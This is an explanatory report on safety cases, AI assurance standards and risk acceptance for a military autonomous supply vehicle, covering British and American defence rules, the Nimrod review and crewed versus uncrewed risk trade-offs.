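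In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to stop using contractors. His memorandum cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work not required by law. Hegseth argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that so small a staff might not be able to oversee important programmes adequately. Supporters of the cut could reply that the services still have their own testers and that the law still requires operational tests for major programmes. The office concentrates on large programmes, so cheap ground robots may also fall outside its scrutiny.

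Reed's concern is still serious for self-driving vehicles. Somebody independent has to ask how many interventions a trial involved, whether the software changed partway through, and whether the simulator matches the real terrain. Answering these questions takes specialist staff and time, and a programme manager with a deadline has little incentive to ask them.

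## Making the safety argument and keeping it current

An official who must decide whether the supply vehicle may drive itself past the village will receive a list of hazards, test reports and braking calculations. Somebody must also explain why these documents together show that the trip is safe enough. Britain's armed forces require that explanation as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

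### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle stops within 2 metres at 5 km/h". *Evidence* establishes facts that people can trust, such as the record of 50 braking tests. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it might be that the tests used a full load on the wettest clay along the route. Engineers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious, and a reader may then not notice if all 50 tests took place on dry ground.

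A claim also needs a *context*, because it holds only in a particular setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 7* (2026) says a project should set out the operating envelope in the safety case during design, and evaluate in advance the risks of going beyond it. Before anyone radios to ask the supply vehicle to carry a wounded soldier, the project should already have assessed the risk.

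Finally, the safety case should record doubts about its claims. In the Assurance 2.0 method, an objection that could overturn a claim is called a *defeater*. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk.

ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's online guidance on buying equipment safely, prefers deductive arguments, in which the evidence already contains the conclusion, to inductive ones, which extrapolate from the evidence. Arguments that rest on expert judgement or custom rank last. The guidance also gives more weight to evidence about the product than to evidence of how carefully its developers worked.

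### A case for driving past the village

The engineers want to claim that, in step 2, the supply vehicle is safe enough to drive itself past the village while a soldier supervises it. The claim applies to a specified version of the hardware and software, with the vehicle carrying cargo at 5 km/h on the stretch of field track nearest the houses and one soldier watching only that vehicle. "Safe enough" here means no more than one serious injury in 100,000 trips. Four sub-claims support the main one, and all the test results are invented.

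| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person is in the vehicle's path on no more than one trip in 50 | A month of counts from a camera beside the track | Harvest time, or soldiers retreating along the track |
| 2. The soldier fails to press stop in time for no more than one person in 20 | 60 unannounced dummies, all noticed in time | A soldier who has come to trust the software |
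| 3. The monitor and bumper fail to protect no more than one in 100 of the people the soldier misses | 300 dummies with the stop button switched off, and no failures | Something that hides a person from both soldier and monitor |
| 4. The brakes work whenever the soldier, the monitor, the bumper or a lost link triggers them | Braking tests on wet clay, and deliberate faults | One fault that disables both brake circuits |

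The argument is that a person gets hurt only if someone is in the way, the soldier fails to stop the vehicle, and the monitor and bumper also fail. Multiplying 1/50 by 1/20 by 1/100 gives one injury in 100,000 trips, which exactly meets the target. The calculation cautiously treats every collision as a serious injury, but the two limits from the dummy tests each have 95 per cent confidence, so confidence that both are right could be as low as 90 per cent. Sub-claim 4 has no number of its own because sub-claims 2 and 3 both depend on it, since the stop button and the monitor fail if the brakes do.

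The weakest evidence is from the 60 dummies in sub-claim 2. The soldiers encountered them in their first few weeks, before they had learned how rarely the software makes a mistake. Like the drivers in the test-track experiment, they may later see an obstacle and still wait for the vehicle to stop by itself. Sixty more dummies in the third month, late in a shift, would provide stronger evidence than several hundred in the first week.

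The most serious defeater concerns sub-claim 3, which is about people the soldier has already missed. The testers measured how often the monitor fails for dummies in general, but the people a soldier misses are likely to be hard to detect, such as somebody lying in long grass at dusk. If the monitor and bumper fail for one in ten of these people, the result is one injury in 10,000 trips, ten times the limit. The testers should therefore find out which dummies the soldiers were slowest to notice and test the monitor on those.

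One doubt remains because all the dummies were adult-sized, and the claim is about a village where children live. Until the testers have repeated the trials with smaller dummies, a soldier drives the vehicle remotely past the village outside curfew hours. ASEMS calls such a restriction a caveat, and asks how the project will tell people about it, how it will enforce it, and whether it adds hazards or interacts badly with other caveats. This one adds a hazard because control is now handed over at each end of the village, so the vehicle has to stop at both points, as it already does before the last kilometre.

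### The British rules

According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the January 2005 version of the British Defence Standard 00-56 moved away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers instead had to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence, which gave them more freedom in how they worked.

The current Issue 8 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Comprehensibility is easy to neglect in a document that runs to hundreds of pages. Contractors must also provide diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The village case does this poorly because sub-claims 2 and 3 rely on the same dummies. If the dummies are warmer or brighter than real people, both results will be too favourable.

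If the contract requires it, the contractor also writes a *command summary*, which gives the officer in charge the assumptions and limits for safe use. This may be the only part of the safety case that anyone at the depot reads. For the supply vehicle, it could fit on a card: a limit of 5 km/h near the village, one soldier per vehicle, and no passengers.

A second set of rules deals with AI. The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. JSP 936 requires a project to analyse the hazards that AI introduces and include them in the safety case for the whole system. The team cannot assess the detector separately from the vehicle and leave the vehicle's engineers to discover what the detector misses.

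JSP 936 also introduces *assurance risk*, which is the risk that comes from the checking process. Engineers may be unable to check an AI component properly because its requirements are vague, its behaviour is unpredictable, or nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. If that leaves too much risk, the project must not use AI. JSP 936 doesn't set a threshold for this, so two teams could disagree about when the prohibition applies.

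JSP 936 also allows a project to argue that AI is no riskier than the human decisions it replaces. The supply vehicle's engineers would struggle to support this argument because they have only 60 remotely driven trips to compare with, far too few to show how often a soldier at the controls would injure somebody. A cover note describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A buyer who is told that a product follows JSP 936 should therefore ask which requirements it meets today.

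### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, published by Underwriters Laboratories. McDermid and colleagues note that it is intended for use across different industries. Developers who follow it write a safety case and work through long lists of topics, and must explain any they leave out. The standard does not dictate a design or set a maximum accident rate. It is meant for products that operate without a human supervisor, so it suits the supply vehicle's night runs better than it suits step 2. An army would still have to add topics covering an enemy who wants the vehicle to fail.

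The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides much of the detail that UL 4600 and the British standard lack on how to make a safety argument for a neural network. The table shows its six stages applied to the supply vehicle's person detector.

| Stage | Work on the person detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | State what the vehicle needs from the detector, and where: warning of any person on the track in time to stop |
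| 2. Requirements | Turn that into something testable, such as a maximum miss rate for people lying down 13 metres away at night |
| 3. Data | Specify relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data, and justify the choice |
| 4. Learning | Train the network, record the decisions made and run internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the network against each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the vehicle, test it with the real camera and computer, and log its errors |

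Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. If the network misses too many people at stage 5, the developers may have to return to stage 3 for better images. McDermid and colleagues fit the resulting argument into a larger method for the whole vehicle, and then into the overall safety case. The larger method covers matters such as the vehicle leaving its operating limits.

AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given and relies on the wider safety case to justify them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for software that learns by trial and error, and demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle. One of the paper's requirements appears to allow a collision on one mission in ten, though the wording is ambiguous. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a supply vehicle could meet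 such a requirement and still be dangerous. Chen and colleagues also find that AMLAS concentrates on development, does not fully cover software that keeps learning in use, and depends on a lot of manual work.

### Arguments and tracked hazards

The American approach starts from the hazards. MIL-STD-882E, whose ratings decide how much work the software needs, also requires a programme to track each hazard from discovery until the system leaves service. Fratrik calls this tracking the foundation of the standard's safety assessment. Each hazard's record lists its causes, possible mishaps and safeguards, and who accepted the risk. Programmes also carry out numbered tasks, such as a preliminary hazard analysis.

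The British and American approaches tend to fail in different ways. A British safety case can be persuasive but omit a hazard, while an American programme can complete every task without anyone explaining why the results together show that the vehicle is safe. For example, the braking and detector tests might both be complete, but on different versions of the software.

The difference is smaller in practice because British contractors must also keep a *hazard log*, a continually updated record of hazards and possible accidents. The supply vehicle's engineers link the two approaches. For each sub-claim, they cite the hazard records behind it, and for each safeguard in a record, they list the sub-claims that depend on it. Someone who wants to remove the stop button can look it up and see that sub-claim 2 would no longer hold.

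Software can maintain these links. Fratrik mentions a modelling language that can hold fault trees, STPA and safety arguments in one place. It has no built-in structures for American hazard tracking, so Fratrik's company designed its own. The company had tried them only on example systems and had a product to promote. For a single supply vehicle, a well-kept spreadsheet would probably be enough.

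### The Nimrod review

The best argument against safety cases is that they encourage people to confirm what they want to believe. The writer of a safety case knows from the start what the conclusion should be and looks for evidence to support it.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review of the loss, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that they treated the case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire danger and prevented the loss.

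The supply vehicle's unit could easily make the same mistake. After 100 quiet trips under supervision, everyone at the depot will feel sure the vehicle is safe, but so few trips provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare injuries. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes draw safety case diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

Independent review is one safeguard. Under Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry appoints any independent safety auditor, so the contractor cannot choose a friendly one. The contractor must also give the auditor reasonable access to the safety information. This helps, but the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave's review criticised that adviser as well. An auditor needs enough time to read the evidence and must be able to withhold approval without losing the next contract.

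The other answer is to look for evidence against the claim. ASEMS calls for people to keep trying to refute a safety case throughout the life of the system, and to question the whole case if evidence undermines an argument they had accepted. It also treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion. Assurance 2.0 goes further by having developers list the reasons a system might be unsafe and try to eliminate each one. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias among its practical limitations, and a team that wants approval can choose objections it knows how to answer.

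The search for contrary evidence seems the more useful of the two, because an outsider can check who raised each objection and whether the answer was any good. The unit gives the job to soldiers from another company, who have a week on a closed track to try to make the vehicle hit a dummy. If they succeed, they have done their job well, and the engineers have a defeater to deal with before the vehicle is used near civilians.

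### When obstacle detection replaces the soldier

A safety case describes the vehicle as it was on a particular day. The biggest change ahead for the supply vehicle is the move to unsupervised night runs, when it will rely on obstacle detection instead of a soldier with a stop button.

Fratrik describes a similar change. The engineers of a self-driving vehicle identify four safeguards: a feature that disables computer control while a person is driving, an emergency stop for the safety driver, a mechanism that makes the vehicle carry out commands reliably, and reliable object detection. Only the first two are ready in the first round of development. When the other two are ready to replace the safety driver, the engineers find every hazard analysis linked to the emergency stop and assess whether the new safeguards are an adequate substitute.

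The supply vehicle's engineers do the same and find seven hazard records that relied on the soldier.

| Hazard | What the soldier did | Does obstacle detection replace this? | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing on the track | Pressed stop | Yes, in tested conditions | Monitor and bumper |
| Person lying in a rut | Pressed stop, if the video showed them | Partly | Separate tests for people lying down |
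| Vehicle leaves the cleared track | Noticed the wrong surroundings | No | Satellite position compared with distance travelled |
| Freshly dug earth, perhaps a mine | Recognised it and backed away | No | Remote drive within the past 48 hours, and patrol reports |
| Driving computer freezes with the motors running | Pressed stop | No | Monitor applies the brakes |
| Cargo starts to smoke | Stopped and warned people | No | None yet |
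| Vehicle injures somebody | Called for help | No | Bumper stops the vehicle, which sends an alert if it has a link |

Obstacle detection fully replaces the soldier in one of seven cases. The engineers can address the smoking cargo hazard with a heat sensor or by leaving ammunition off the night runs. The last hazard is harder to address because, if the enemy is jamming the link, nobody may know about the injury until the vehicle fails to arrive, possibly 40 minutes later. The engineers find no good safeguard for this, so they leave the record open for the official to see.

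Without the soldier, the village figures give an injury risk of 1/50 × 1/100, or one injury in 5,000 trips. To get back to one in 100,000 trips, the detector, monitor and bumper together may fail for no more than one person in 2,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 encounters with dummies without a failure, compared with 300 when a soldier was watching.

Removing the soldier also changes who can judge the evidence. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains that in the Royal Navy, engineers show that a machine is safe to operate, while training staff show that people can operate it safely. Similarly, a British car needs a roadworthiness test and its driver needs a licence. A vehicle that drives itself needs something like both, but training staff know how to examine a soldier, not a set of training images, and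 the usual equipment checks do not cover a network's decisions. The paper therefore proposes a third kind of approval, for a machine that is safe to operate itself safely. Spayne and colleagues were still testing the idea through interviews, and they expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify.

### Software updates

Most changes are smaller than removing the soldier and happen much more often. JSP 936 requires engineers to test both the new and existing behaviour of an updated AI component. One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. Testing only the new ability would not reveal the loss.

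Defence Standard 00-56 requires a record of the exact configuration of every vehicle delivered. During the week it takes to install an update on the unit's 50 supply vehicles, some will run the old software and others the new, but they will look identical. The standard also calls for a way to return to the previous configuration, as far as is reasonably practicable. The engineers test this return as well as the update, because the old software may not read the new maps or may contain a security flaw that the update fixed.

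Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier of an AI model can update it without the owner's control, so that the safety case no longer describes the system in use. They mostly discuss large language models, but a bought-in detector could create the same problem. The unit's contract therefore forbids automatic updates, and the vehicle checks its software version before it leaves the depot.

Lee and colleagues also propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements. In the village case, for example, if a person really is in the vehicle's path on only one trip in 50, there is only about a 2 per cent chance of four or more such encounters in 50 trips. So the unit sets its alarm at four. When the alarm goes off, the engineers review sub-claim 1, even if every encounter ended well.

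### Reports from the field

Contractors who support a system in service under Defence Standard 00-56 must collect reports of accidents, incidents and near misses, and compare them with what the safety case predicted. They must also look for signs that people are using the system outside its limits. The standard's notes recommend automatic logging for systems that work remotely, because an incident might otherwise go unnoticed. This applies particularly to night runs, when the only record of a near miss may be a sudden stop.

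A useful report gives the software version, place, light, weather and speed, and what the vehicle and any people nearby did. The engineers then match it to a hazard record. Fratrik warns that matching by hand can be difficult because the analyses often run to hundreds or thousands of lines. If no record fits, the engineers have probably found an unlisted hazard.

Unexpected behaviour is harder to classify than an accident because autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly by design. Engineers working to the British standard therefore have to find out whether the behaviour is part of the design or evidence against the safety case. Suppose the supply vehicle brakes hard beside the same gate three nights in a row. The monitor may be correctly detecting a swinging chain, or its laser sensor may be failing, so the night runs stop until someone finds the cause.

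Keeping the safety argument current depends on soldiers reporting what went wrong. Ukraine awards crews points for successful missions, which gives them little reason to spend time writing up a near miss. An army that uses such a scheme could also award points for useful incident reports.

### When to go back a step

ASEMS lists reasons the safety case should be revised, including changes to the operating environment or the equipment's role, information from accidents and inspections, and modifications that affect safety. During the review, the unit's rule is to return the vehicle to the last step whose safety argument does not depend on what has changed.

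| Trigger | What the unit does | When it can move on again |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the detector | Returns to supervised driving, which does not rely on the detector | After repeating the tests for every posture, by day and at night |
| A mechanic replaces the monitor's laser sensor | Returns to remote driving, because steps 2 and 3 both rely on the monitor | After repeating the fault tests and dummy trials |
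| Shelling forces a new route around part of the track | Drives the new part remotely | After mapping it and checking the operating limits there |
| The count of people on the track reaches the alarm level | Returns to remote driving near the village | After revising sub-claim 1 and the calculation |
| A vehicle hits somebody, or nearly does, and nobody can explain it | Returns every vehicle with the same software to remote driving | After finding the cause and reviewing the whole case |

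Under this rule, a unit that replaces a laser sensor with an identical one can still lose several nights of unsupervised deliveries while it repeats the tests. Soldiers may have to carry the supplies on foot in the meantime, which could well be more dangerous than using a vehicle with an untested sensor. Defence Standard 00-56 recognises that the ministry may refuse a safety change because of operational necessity, with the aim of restoring safety as soon as possible. A commander might likewise have good reason to continue the night runs. The engineers can describe the extra risk but have no authority to accept it.

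## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

The supply vehicle's engineers have found the hazards, added safeguards and made their safety argument, but they still estimate one serious injury in 100,000 trips and have no good safeguard for an injury that nobody notices. The *risk acceptance authority*, the official who may accept a given level of residual risk for the armed force, now decides whether the night runs may start.

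Requiring a signature to accept the remaining risk is useful because someone with the power to refuse, or to pay for another safeguard, has to look at the risk before the vehicle goes near people, although the signature itself does not make the vehicle safer.

### Who signs in the United States

MIL-STD-882E leaves the naming of the officials who accept risk to the Department of Defense's own instructions, according to AcqNotes, a guide to American defence buying. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the risk level from the matrix determines which official must sign.

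| Risk level | Who accepts it | Users' representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive (the service's top buying official) or the defence acquisition executive | Must formally agree first |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

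The *user representative* speaks for the soldiers who will operate and maintain the vehicle, and can block the acceptance of a Serious or High risk by refusing to agree to it. This check is valuable because the officials buying the vehicle have to deliver it on time, while the soldiers have to work beside it. Villagers near the track have no representative with this power.

The number of trips engineers count when they rate a risk can determine who has to accept it. The risk of the night runs is High over a year of 300 trips but Serious for a single trip. In the US Army, the top acquisition official would decide whether to accept a High risk, and an official one level lower would decide on a Serious one.

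### One acceptance for each event

Somebody must accept a known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it, which means before the first test. According to 2012 slides published by NDIA, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. The same hazard may need several acceptances for different events if the risk has increased. For example, a programme manager might accept a Medium risk for braking tests with everyone 40 metres away. Letting visitors stand beside the track for a demonstration would need a new decision, possibly by a more senior official.

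Somebody could misuse this rule by dividing the runs into blocks. Together, the year's 300 night runs are rated High, but a block of 50 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious injury, which is rated only Serious. The lower official could therefore accept all 300 runs, in six blocks, without the higher official's approval. Accepting the risk one block at a time is still useful because each decision is a chance to stop. The higher official should approve the plan for the whole year, and each new record should give the total risk accepted so far.

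Experience in the field can also change the estimated risk. MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires officials to accept the revised risk if mishap reports or users' comments show that it is higher or lower than previously thought.

### The reorganised American offices

Since late 2025, the US services have been moving authority to *portfolio acquisition executives* (PAEs), who control wider groups of related programmes. The Air Force gave all its program executive officers this title on 4 July 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonyms in the service's model of its buying process until the policies are updated, so an Air Force PAE would presumably accept Serious risks.

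The Army's arrangement is less clear. *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (U.S. Army, 2025) says the Army has six PAEs, each responsible for everything from requirements to testing and foreign sales. But the Army has also created *capability program executives*, and *Army transforms acquisition process to enhance ammunition support for warfighters* (U.S. Army) reports that the one for combat logistics has absorbed the former program executive office for combat support. The Army's announcements do not specify which of these officials now counts as being at the level of a program executive officer.

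The rule has barely changed. Slides published by NDIA (2015) quote the same three levels from an instruction of January 2015. In late August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still gave the November 2020 version of the engineering instruction. A programme manager with a Serious risk should therefore get a written delegation that names the official who can accept it, rather than guess from job titles.

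A new Army policy also gives PAEs the authority for *materiel release*, the decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to give to soldiers (McCallum, 2026, *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*). Materiel release is separate from risk acceptance, so a PAE could be ready to release the supply vehicle and still need the Army's top buying official to accept a High risk.

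A good argument for giving one leader so much authority is that they can weigh safety against the need for the equipment, and nobody can blame a delay on another office. The danger is that the leader who has to deliver quickly also supervises the people who might object. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives PAEs direct authority over testers and systems engineers. If the user representative also worked for the PAE, their agreement would be worth much less. The Army's PAEs report to a separate command on requirements, which may preserve some independence.

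The strategy also calls for rewarding managers for taking risks that "result in successful outcomes". Outcomes are a poor way to judge decisions about rare accidents. An official who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone will look successful 999 times in 1,000, however bad the decision was.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers have a legal duty to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) applies this duty to all defence activities. It requires people to reduce risks to *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). To meet this requirement, the person controlling an activity must show that any further safeguard would take money, time and effort grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

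Suppose the supply vehicle lasts 500 trips. At one serious injury in 100,000 trips, the expected number of serious injuries over its life is 0.005. A second laser sensor would halve that, preventing 0.0025 injuries. If the ministry valued preventing a serious injury at £1 million (an invented figure), the sensor would be worth £2,500 per vehicle. The unit should fit a £4,000 sensor, because the cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly. It could refuse one that cost £100,000, 40 times the benefit. The ministry's guidance sets no ratio, so the cases in between need judgement.

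This strict test applies to the upper part of the tolerable range. In the lower part, a further safety measure can be left out if its cost exceeds its benefit. A very small risk needs no detailed demonstration.

A risk can be ALARP and still be high, because there may be no reasonable way to reduce it further. The official must therefore also decide whether the risk is *tolerable*, meaning worth taking for what the activity achieves. Above a certain level, only exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or the need to save a life, can justify the risk.

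The tolerable level of risk can differ between peace and war. The night runs might be tolerable when the alternative is sending soldiers on foot under enemy drones, but might not be on a peacetime exercise, where a truck could deliver the same load in daylight. The wartime acceptance should not carry over when the unit brings the vehicle home.

### Passing risk up the chain of command

In Britain, a *duty holder* is responsible for making sure that risks to life from hazardous military activities are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For a medium risk, staff review their safeguards and consider asking their superiors for money or authority to add more. For a high risk, they consider stopping the activity unless it is militarily essential. A duty holder, commander or other named risk owner must also formally acknowledge the risk. For a very high risk, they stop, except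 in rare cases when an urgent military task justifies continuing. The most senior leader, duty holder or other risk owner makes that decision.

Superiors can often do more about a risk than their subordinates. In the supply vehicle's case, a captain can lower the speed limit, a brigade commander can change the route, and the ministry can buy a better sensor. Each should do whatever is practicable to reduce the risk before passing it up, rather than just look for someone willing to sign for it.

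The rating has to be precise enough to show when a risk should move up. The matrix that the UK Ministry of Defence recommends for whole organisations is based on events per year, and its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5 per cent. The night runs' risk of 3 in 1,000 falls into that band and would stay there even if it were ten times higher. The ministry allows other scales for safety cases, such as events per kilometre, and the unit needs one of those.

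### Two decisions that people confuse

Officials and commanders both talk about "accepting the risk", but they are making different decisions.

| | Accepting the design's residual risk | Accepting the risk of one mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An acquisition official or duty holder | The commander sending the vehicle |
| When | Before the vehicle can hurt anyone | Before departure |
| Question | Is this version safe enough for this use, within these limits? | Is tonight's delivery worth tonight's risk? |
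| Basis | Tests, the safety case and averages over many trips | The weather, the enemy, people on the track and the need for supplies |
| How long it lasts | Until a set date, a number of trips or a change to the vehicle | Until the vehicle returns or the plan changes |

An official who confuses approving a vehicle's design with deciding to use it on a particular run may approve a poor design because commanders can always choose not to use it. But a commander cannot fix a faulty detector when the vehicle is about to leave the depot. A commander who confuses the two decisions may assume that approval means a particular run is safe.

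Suppose the forward position needs ammunition, and a platoon is withdrawing along the supply track in the dark. The estimate of one serious injury in 100,000 trips assumes that a person is in the vehicle's path on one trip in 50. If that chance is one in two tonight, the risk rises to one in 4,000. The unit also knows that soldiers will be on the track, which is outside the operating limits, so the official's acceptance of the risk does not cover this trip.

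The commander may have emergency authority to send the vehicle anyway. To make a real decision, the commander needs to know:

- which operating limits the run would break
- the estimated risk in tonight's conditions, and how uncertain it is
- who could get hurt, including civilians
- which faults are known and which safeguards are not working
- whether anyone can stop or recall the vehicle after it leaves
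- what the alternatives would risk, such as waiting two hours, driving it remotely or sending four soldiers on foot.

"Approved, with High residual risk" contains almost none of this. Australian policy recognised the problem for equipment bought urgently. *Urgent Operational Requirements* (Cant and Mahony, 2011) explains that the buying organisation often cannot promise users that such equipment is free of risk, so it has to understand the technical risks and explain them so that users can make an informed decision. For the supply vehicle, a card can list the facts that stay the same, but the soldiers operating the vehicle have to add the rest each night.

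### What a good acceptance record contains

The record should let a stranger work out what the official accepted and why. The supply vehicle's might look like this.

| Entry | For the night runs |
|---|---|
| Harm | The vehicle hits a person, possibly fatally |
| Configuration | Vehicle, sensors and exact software version |
| Permitted use | Cargo only, on the mapped 11 km, within the written limits |
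| Estimated risk | One serious injury in 100,000 trips, or about 3 in 1,000 for 300 trips |
| Weakest evidence | How often people will be on the track |
| Known gaps | If the link is jammed, nobody may notice an injury |
| Who bears the risk | Soldiers using the track, and villagers who break curfew |
| Rejected alternatives | Remote driving, because of jamming; carrying parties, because of drones |
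| Users' view | The representative's agreement or objection, in their own words |
| Decision | Name, office, authority to accept this level of risk, and date |
| End | An expiry date, a maximum number of runs, and events that end it sooner |

Recording the rejected alternatives, which are easy to leave out, helps later readers see when the reasons for the decision no longer hold. If the jamming stops, for instance, a soldier could drive the vehicle remotely for the whole route, and the case for running it unsupervised becomes much weaker.

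### A crewed and an uncrewed supply run

The hardest decisions about accepting risk are those that move it from one group of people to another. Suppose a different unit supplies a position by driving through a town, which is much more dangerous than the field track. The unit can use a crewed truck or a highly autonomous vehicle.

| Expected casualties | Crewed truck | Uncrewed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
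| Crew, per run | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bystanders, per run | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Total, per run | 0.0102 | 0.001 |
| Total, over 300 runs | 3.06 | 0.3 |

Removing the crew cuts total casualties about tenfold but makes the run five times as dangerous for bystanders. If enemy drones cause most of the crew casualties, the safety rating would mainly reflect the added danger to bystanders, because it covers unintended harm by the vehicle and not harm from the threat. An official who looked only at the rating would miss the main reason for removing the crew. Braun and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the harm expected with and without a system.

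These figures give a strong argument for accepting autonomy, because it lowers total harm. If the unit kept the crew to protect bystanders, it would expect 0.01 more crew casualties and 0.0008 fewer bystander casualties per run, or 12.5 more crew casualties for each bystander casualty prevented. Many people think soldiers should take risks to protect civilians, but few would accept that ratio.

Koopman and Widen raised the "risk subsidy" objection to relying on such totals in a 2023 paper on self-driving cars, which Braun and colleagues cite. Suppose one run in 20 falls on market day, when the streets are full. The uncrewed vehicle's bystander risk might be 0.0162 on those runs and 0.0002 on the others, which still averages 0.001. If the truck's risks are the same every day, the uncrewed vehicle is more dangerous on market days even by total harm, at 0.0162 casualties per run against the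 truck's 0.0102.

The unit can respond to this objection by using the truck on market days and the uncrewed vehicle on all other days. Bystanders are then no worse off than before, and the total falls to 0.0007 casualties per run, which is lower than with either vehicle alone.

In reply, Braun and colleagues offer a separate balance for each scenario. This would reveal the problem on market days, but not an unfair division of risk between groups. If the uncrewed vehicle's bystander risk were 0.001 every day, each day's balance would favour that vehicle, but the townspeople would still bear five times the risk so that the crew could stay at home. They might reasonably accept that if the supplies help to defend the town, but not if the supplies could reach the position by another road.

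Lower total harm is a strong reason to accept an uncrewed vehicle, but it should not be the only test. The official should also set a limit on the risk to bystanders in each foreseeable condition and require every practicable safeguard for them. For example, if driving through the town at 5 km/h halves the risk to bystanders and adds ten minutes to the trip, the official should require that speed, even though the crew is already safer outside the vehicle.

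The two figures may also rest on very different evidence. The crew figure could come from years of recorded losses, while the bystander figure might come from a few weeks of tests with dummies. If the true bystander risk is ten times the estimate, nearly all of the advantage disappears.

### When waiting costs more lives

Safety work takes time, and in a war people may die while it continues. Suppose the engineers want another six months to improve the uncrewed vehicle, during which the unit would make 150 runs. The unit would expect about 1.5 casualties if it used the truck for those runs and 0.15 if it used the unimproved vehicle. On these estimates, waiting for the improvements would lead to more casualties than using the vehicle with its defects.

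The conclusion changes only if the bystander figure is more than about ten times too low. By the zero-failure rule, 300 test runs without a collision would rule out a collision rate above one in 100 runs with 95 per cent confidence, provided that dummies appear as often and in the same ways as people do in the town. Ten vehicles each making three runs a day would need ten days. This short test is much better here than six months of testing or none, because it checks for the error that would change the decision.

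Cant and Mahony argue that urgency can justify some risks other than safety risks almost by itself. For example, it makes little sense to delay equipment to avoid technical failure if the delay also leaves troops without it. But needing equipment urgently doesn't make it less likely to injure people. Officials can weigh that danger against the mission only if somebody has assessed it, so the safety work has to go faster too. Cant and Mahony mention urgent purchases that never entered service because the safety risk was too high.

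Urgent buying can become routine. In 2009 a senior British official reported that the defence ministry's buying organisation had recently handled about 1,600 urgent requirements and delivered 700 new items of equipment, often in under six months. Australian policy at about that time let only the government, the chief of the defence force and the heads of the services accept the risks when there was no time for the normal process. Getting approval at that level takes longer than getting it locally, but it stops a team under pressure from waiving its own checks.

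### How temporary acceptances become permanent

During the Falklands War in 1982, Britain urgently fitted Nimrod aircraft for mid-air refuelling so that they could fly for 20 hours. As a result, fuel flowed in flight through pipes close to a hot duct. Engineers revised the design in 1989 to meet the normal standard, but the danger remained. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan. The Haddon-Cave review concluded that fuel that leaked as a result of this refuelling had most likely ignited on the duct. By then the urgent modification was 24 years old, and delays to a replacement had kept the aircraft flying past its planned retirement.

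The 1989 revision shows that a second review is not enough if the reviewers miss the hazard. More often, nobody does a second review. The unit comes to depend on the equipment, the people who knew about the shortcuts move to other jobs, and each month without an incident makes the missing work seem less important.

The US Army's new release process could create the same problem. In a six-month trial with 26 programmes, teams chose their requirements partly by how urgently the equipment was needed, how long it would last and how many the Army would field. One drone programme delivered more than eight months sooner, according to McCallum. It makes sense to set lighter requirements for 20 vehicles meant for one winter than for 2,000 meant to last 20 years. But the reasons for the lighter requirements no longer hold if the Army keeps the 20 vehicles and buys hundreds more.

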